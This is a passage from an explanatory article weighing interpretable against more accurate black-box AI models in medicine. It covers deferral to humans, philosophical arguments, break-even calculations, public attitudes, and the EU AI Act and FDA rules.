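| | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rule models decided and agreed | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree decided | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
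| Only the rule set decided | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Referred | 6.5% | – | 70.4% |

Where both rule models agreed, readable rules were almost as accurate as the black box. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from kidneys that only one rule model decided. XGBoost did worse on these than on the referred ones, so the system didn't refer some of the hardest cases. Referring them too would have reduced the extra cost from 9% to about 3%, but tripled the number of referrals. All referrals went to XGBoost, so the study didn't test whether people would have decided them better.

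Because the rules are readable, experts can also check all 113 of them instead of thousands of individual decisions. The researchers had a language model compare the rules with medical papers. It suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. Six of the eight concerned kidneys with acute injury, which offices have often struggled to place but which recent studies suggest can work well after a transplant. Measuring accuracy on past decisions would not have revealed this problem. Doctors still need to confirm the model's suggestions.

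Hybrid models can explain decisions for some groups more often than for others. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, tested four methods on data about criminal defendants, income and employment. In one hybrid, a rule predicts that defendants aged 30 or over with no earlier crimes won't reoffend, and a random forest handles everyone the rules don't cover. When fewer members of a group fit the rules, fewer of them get an explained decision.

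The researchers compared the share of people in each group whose cases the rules decided. In several instances the largest gap between groups was close to 100 percentage points, so nearly everyone in one group got a readable decision and almost nobody in another did. The gaps were usually largest when the rules and the black box each handled a substantial share of cases. With one method, African American defendants generally got fewer rule-based decisions than other groups. Limiting the gap to five points during training reduced it substantially on new data, with little loss of accuracy. But whether a particular person got a readable decision still often depended on which of several equally accurate models the developer chose.

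### What the person needs

Deferral relies on the person staying as accurate on referred cases as she was before, but referral changes the mix of cases she sees. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that three deferral methods refer rare classes disproportionately. On chest X-rays, methods that referred 10% of all cases referred 38% to 48% of those in the rare class. This gives the person a chance to catch more rare cases, but she may then see long runs of similar ones.

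To find out how such runs affect people, the researchers asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Participants identified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. They also did worse at identifying galaxies that weren't smooth when those were in the majority. The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix and changed correct answers after a long run of identical ones. Radiologists may react differently because they know that cancer is rare. But CoDoC's results come from decisions that radiologists had made during ordinary screening, and those radiologists might have decided differently if they had seen only the referred mammograms.

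The person also needs time, which a remote assistant doesn't have just before a crash. She needs her own view of the case too, because people tend to follow an AI's advice even when it's wrong. If a mammogram doesn't show the tumour, sending it to a radiologist won't help unless she can order another test.

Referral leaves the model's confident errors unchecked. A hospital can estimate how common these errors are by having people read a random sample of the cases the model did not refer. In the opening example, a sample of 90 of those 900 cases would contain about two of the 20 errors, and about 18 patients would still have a wrong result that nobody had checked.

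## When should the more accurate but less explainable model be used?

A hospital that refers doubtful cases to a person still has to choose a model, because the model decides the other cases by itself. Few people would defend a black box that was no more accurate than an interpretable model. People disagree when the black box is more accurate, as Mirai is than AsymMirai.

### The case for accuracy

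The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can explain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) repeats two of his examples before criticising his conclusion. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. These drugs help patients whether or not their doctors know why they work. London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect another benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy.

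A convincing explanation can be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. A doctor who rejects a model because its reasons seem odd may be relying on a similarly mistaken theory. London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to make predictions and underestimate statistical methods.

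In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described a cancer patient choosing between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. If both rates apply to the same kind of patient, banning it would mean ten fewer cures in every 100 operations. Hinton also doubts that people can explain their decisions much better than networks can. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* gives his example of a handwritten number, which both people and networks can recognize without being able to explain how.

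The two cure rates settle the choice only if the surgeons treat similar patients. They might not:

| | AI surgeon | Human surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are easy cases | 90% | 50% |
| Cure rate for easy cases | 95% | 97% |
| Cure rate for hard cases | 45% | 63% |
| Overall cure rate | 90% | 80% |

Here the human surgeon is better for every patient, and the AI has the higher overall cure rate only because it gets more of the easy cases. A randomised trial would give both surgeons the same mix of cases. Even then, a patient with an unusual tumour would need the cure rates for tumours like hers. Hinton's choice also leaves out an interpretable system that cures 90%. Rudin thinks developers could often build such a system if they tried.

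*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives the case for accuracy a philosophical basis in computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor who uses software to calculate chemotherapy doses doesn't have to follow the calculation, but she needs evidence that the software is reliable. That evidence can come from checks against known solutions and real data, tests of whether the results are an artefact of the model, the software's record in earlier use, and expert judgement.

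Durán and Jongsma argue that explaining a black box with a second program leaves the doctor with the same problem. If the second program produces a heatmap of what the first one did, she has to trust the second program, which she can't follow either. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it is much weaker against a five-line score, because a judge can redo the sum without a second program.

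Reliability "most of the time" is also an average, so it gives a doctor little reason to trust the result for a woman with a rare cancer. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear these algorithms.

Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a doctor should act on every reliable result. They describe software that predicts a life-threatening infection in premature babies. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction and want to be safe, but they weigh the harms differently, and greater accuracy wouldn't settle which of them is right. Durán and Jongsma also think a doctor can be responsible for using a system she doesn't fully understand, as she already is when she uses an MRI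 scanner.

Other researchers put accuracy first because they distrust the available explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods can't reassure a doctor about a decision for an individual patient. They recommended rigorous validation instead. Oakden-Rayner had already shown with the chest drains that a good overall AUC can hide dangerously poor performance on a subgroup, so by her own standard validation has to cover subgroups too. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Ghassemi, still recommends that developers use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

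According to the Science Media Center's *Explainable AI in der Medizin*, a July 2021 commentary in *Science* went further and warned regulators against requiring opaque systems to explain every result, especially in medicine.

### The case for explainability

Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggested a milder rule, under which organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This rule wouldn't forbid black boxes, but it would show whether the organisation had tried an interpretable model.

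Hatherley and colleagues describe Rudin's main proposal as a ban on black boxes unless someone demonstrates that no interpretable model can be as accurate. Nobody could demonstrate that by testing, because there is always another interpretable model to try. A regulator could instead ask for a serious search for an equally accurate interpretable model, but the result might still be unclear.

For example, suppose a hospital tests two models on the 10,000 screened women. At the same recall rate, a black box finds 64 of the 80 cancers and an interpretable model finds 60. Both models find 54, the black box alone finds ten, and the interpretable model alone finds six. If the models were equally good, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about 45% of the time.

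On this evidence, a hospital would therefore have to use the interpretable model if it had to prove the black box superior, but the black box if it had to prove the interpretable model equally good. A larger study in which the models disagreed at the same rate would need about 630 cancers, or 78,000 screened women, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretable models even when they are less accurate. A model helps patients only if doctors use its output well, and doctors sometimes reject a system that has long performed well, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In the studies Hatherley and colleagues cite, it is most common among users who are experts in the field, have seen the system make a mistake, or find it opaque. Even if the aversion is a prejudice, they argue, it gives developers a reason to build models that doctors will accept.

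Suppose that radiologists find 56 of the 80 cancers on their own, 64 if they always use the black box, and 60 if they always use the interpretable model. If they used the black box for only half of the women, chosen at random, they would still find 60. They would therefore find more cancers with the interpretable model only if aversion to the black box led them to use the interpretable model more than twice as often.

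Many doctors are willing to use opaque models, though some may not be. UW News' *Q&A* (2025) reports a survey of 2,206 clinicians in which nearly half had used AI tools for work. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found more cancers with an opaque system than without it. If staff resist such a model, a hospital could try training them before it accepts a less accurate one.

Some doctors don't put accuracy first. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI only to point out suspicious regions, which they would then judge themselves. One said that such a tool "doesn't have to be very accurate". That makes sense for false alarms, which pathologists can dismiss, but missed regions are riskier because pathologists may look less carefully at areas the AI hasn't marked.

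Another argument, made by Grote (2023) in *The Allure of Simplicity*, is that doctors can't tell when to override a model if they can't tell whether its reasons fit medical knowledge. Suppose the pneumonia model gives a patient with asthma a low risk of death at a small hospital with no intensive care unit. A doctor who sees only the number has no reason to doubt it, but one who can see that asthma lowered the risk may realise that the prediction assumes care her hospital can't provide.

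How much a model's reasons help a doctor depends on how accurate she is compared with the model. Grote distinguishes systems about as accurate as a doctor, such as those that act as a second reader of mammograms, from far more accurate systems, such as some that predict kidney failure from health records. In the first case, a doctor can form her own opinion and compare it with the model's. In the second, a prediction that surprises her is probably still right, so she should override it only if she can identify a specific fault, which a readable model might show her.

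Patients may also want reasons. The Prindle Institute (2020) imagines a patient who has just been diagnosed with cancer asking the doctor, "Why do you think I have cancer?" If the diagnosis came from a system that gives no reasons, the doctor has none to pass on. Durán and Jongsma reply that patients mainly need to discuss their treatment options and the risks, which doesn't require explaining the algorithm. They think the real threat to patients' autonomy is a system that offers only one treatment, and an interpretable system could do that too.

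The ability to contest a decision is a stronger reason for explainability than curiosity, but it matters more in some settings than others. A prisoner assessed with the five-line rearrest score can check every point. If his record includes someone else's arrest, he can show how much it changed his score. With COMPAS, whose formula is secret, he could correct the record but not show how much the error had changed his score.

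In cancer screening, a woman who doubts a positive result can have a biopsy, which is better evidence than any explanation of the model. A woman whose cancer the model missed doesn't know there is an error to contest, so an accurate model or a second reader would help her much more than a right to an explanation.

### Does tested accuracy carry over to practice?

The comparison with aspirin holds only if a hospital can rely on a model's test results as it relies on a drug trial. Unlike the drug in a tablet, a model's inputs vary between hospitals with the cameras, the patients and the way staff label the data. Grote therefore argues that claims about a model's performance transfer less reliably than the results of randomised drug trials.

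Interpretable models don't necessarily transfer better. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data, although it can help experts find a shortcut before patients are harmed. He is most hopeful about deep networks with some readable parts, such as the prototype-based model for breast masses now known as IAIA-BL. But IAIA-BL lost about as much accuracy at Emory as the black box did, so making its last steps readable didn't help it transfer to a new hospital.

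People who put accuracy first can accept Grote's point and respond with more testing. A hospital can restrict a model to the exact task and equipment it was tested on, compare it with ordinary care in a trial, and repeat the test when conditions change. Hatherley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was still little evidence that even the most accurate systems improved patients' health. The MASAI trial has since answered part of this objection by testing an opaque system with radiologists in real screening, though it measured cancers rather than deaths.

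Testing the system together with its users would also show whether explanations improve decisions. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial, recommends comparing people with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. It also warns that separate evidence is needed to show that an explanation is faithful, that the user understands it and that the patient benefits.

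So far, such experiments provide little evidence that explanations reliably expose a black box's errors, and in some, people followed wrong advice more often when it came with reasons. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* calls this the "explainability trap" and argues for models that are both validated and interpretable. Most of the experiments tested post-hoc explanations, so they are stronger evidence against adding a heatmap to a black box than against choosing an interpretable model. But an interpretable model's reasons can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

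### How many errors must explanations correct?

A hospital can turn this disagreement into a number. Assume that a much larger study has confirmed the result of the small test, so that the black box finds 64 of every 80 cancers and the interpretable model 60, with equal recall rates. The black box then misses 16 cancers and the interpretable model misses 20. A radiologist also reads each mammogram and catches some of the cancers that the model missed. If she catches a share a of the black box's misses and a share b of the interpretable model's, the interpretable model leads to more cancers found only if

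60 + 20b > 64 + 16a,

which gives

b > 0.2 + 0.8a.

| Misses caught with the black box | Needed with the interpretable model |
|---|---|
| None of 16 | More than 4 of 20 |
| 4 of 16 (25%) | More than 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 8 of 16 (50%) | More than 12 of 20 (60%) |

In every row, the interpretable model's explanations have to help her recover over four more missed cancers than she would with the black box. Catching more than four of the 20 isn't enough, because she would also have caught some of the black box's misses. Cancers that both models miss add to that difference only if she catches them more often when she can see the interpretable model's reasons.

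The calculation must also include any harm the explanations do. If they lead the radiologist to dismiss two cancers that the model correctly flagged, she has to recover more than six others. Extra recalls count too. She might recover six additional cancers but recall 150 more healthy women. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the extra recalls offset three of the six, and the black box is still better. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad, they offset only 1.5, and the interpretable model is slightly better.

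The same reasoning applies to any gap in accuracy. When the two models are equally accurate, which is the case Rudin's proposal addresses, the interpretable model is better if its explanations do any net good. As the gap grows, the explanations must help people correct more errors to make up for it. Nobody has time to read explanations while a self-driving car is moving, so only what engineers learn from them between drives could justify a less accurate classifier.

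Such learning can be valuable, as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data showed. A break-even calculation is only as reliable as its measure of outcomes. One based on past deaths in that data would have favoured whichever model predicted them best, even if that model would have sent patients with asthma home.

A hospital can use the interpretable model to check the black box. In the test above, the interpretable model found six cancers that the black box missed. If a radiologist reviewed every case in which the two models disagreed, she would see those six and the ten that only the black box found. But she would also see many healthy women, and both models would still miss ten of the 80 cancers.

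### What the public prefers

People say they value explanations, but many choose accuracy when they can't have both. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) reports seven studies with a total of 2,475 participants. Participants rated interpretability as more important when the stakes were high and when a resource was scarce, but under those same conditions they still put accuracy first if they had to choose.

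The choice also depends on the setting. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) organised two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability in four scenarios. They favoured accuracy in the two medical scenarios, stroke and kidney transplant, but considered explainability at least as important in recruitment and the rehabilitation of offenders. Jurors who preferred explanations said these could help people find biases and learn how to do better next time. Such information is more useful to an unsuccessful job applicant than to a patient having a stroke, who mostly needs the right diagnosis quickly.

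The juries had only 36 members in total, but they had much longer to think than people answering a questionnaire. Participants in both projects were told how accurate each system was. Real patients rarely get an accuracy figure that applies to them, so the results show what people want if they can trust the figure. Someone who doubts it could reasonably prefer a model that they or their doctor can check. Public preferences also don't show whether a hospital's explanations work. If an explanation makes a doctor miss more of the model's mistakes, a patient who wants the doctor to catch them has no reason to want it.

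### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires hospitals to use an interpretable model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately (Article 13). The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. However, they have to describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so a developer can comply with a black-box model.

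Article 14, on human oversight, requires the developer to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. A heatmap might help a hospital meet this requirement, but the Article doesn't prescribe one. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that a radiologist who can override a system won't necessarily do so in the right cases.

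Article 86 comes closest to a right to contest. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't entitle her to follow the model's calculation.

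The three Articles don't all cover the same systems. As adopted, the Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent safety assessment, and Articles 13 and 14 then apply. Article 86 covers only a separate list of uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and emergency patient triage. A rejected borrower can therefore demand an explanation under Article 86, but a woman whose mammogram was misread generally can't. Cars fall under separate vehicle legislation, so none of the three Articles applies to them directly, but the European Commission must take the requirements of Articles 13 and 14 into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

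The duties in Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

In the United States, explainability helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a system that reads mammograms is a medical device even if it is fully interpretable.

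The FDA's guidance on transparency is less demanding than Rudin's proposal. In principles published with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024, the agency advises developers to communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and to describe its logic when that information is available. The principles aren't binding. They also don't include a recommendation to report how accurate an interpretable model would have been, so a hospital that wants that comparison has to request the figures or run the test itself.
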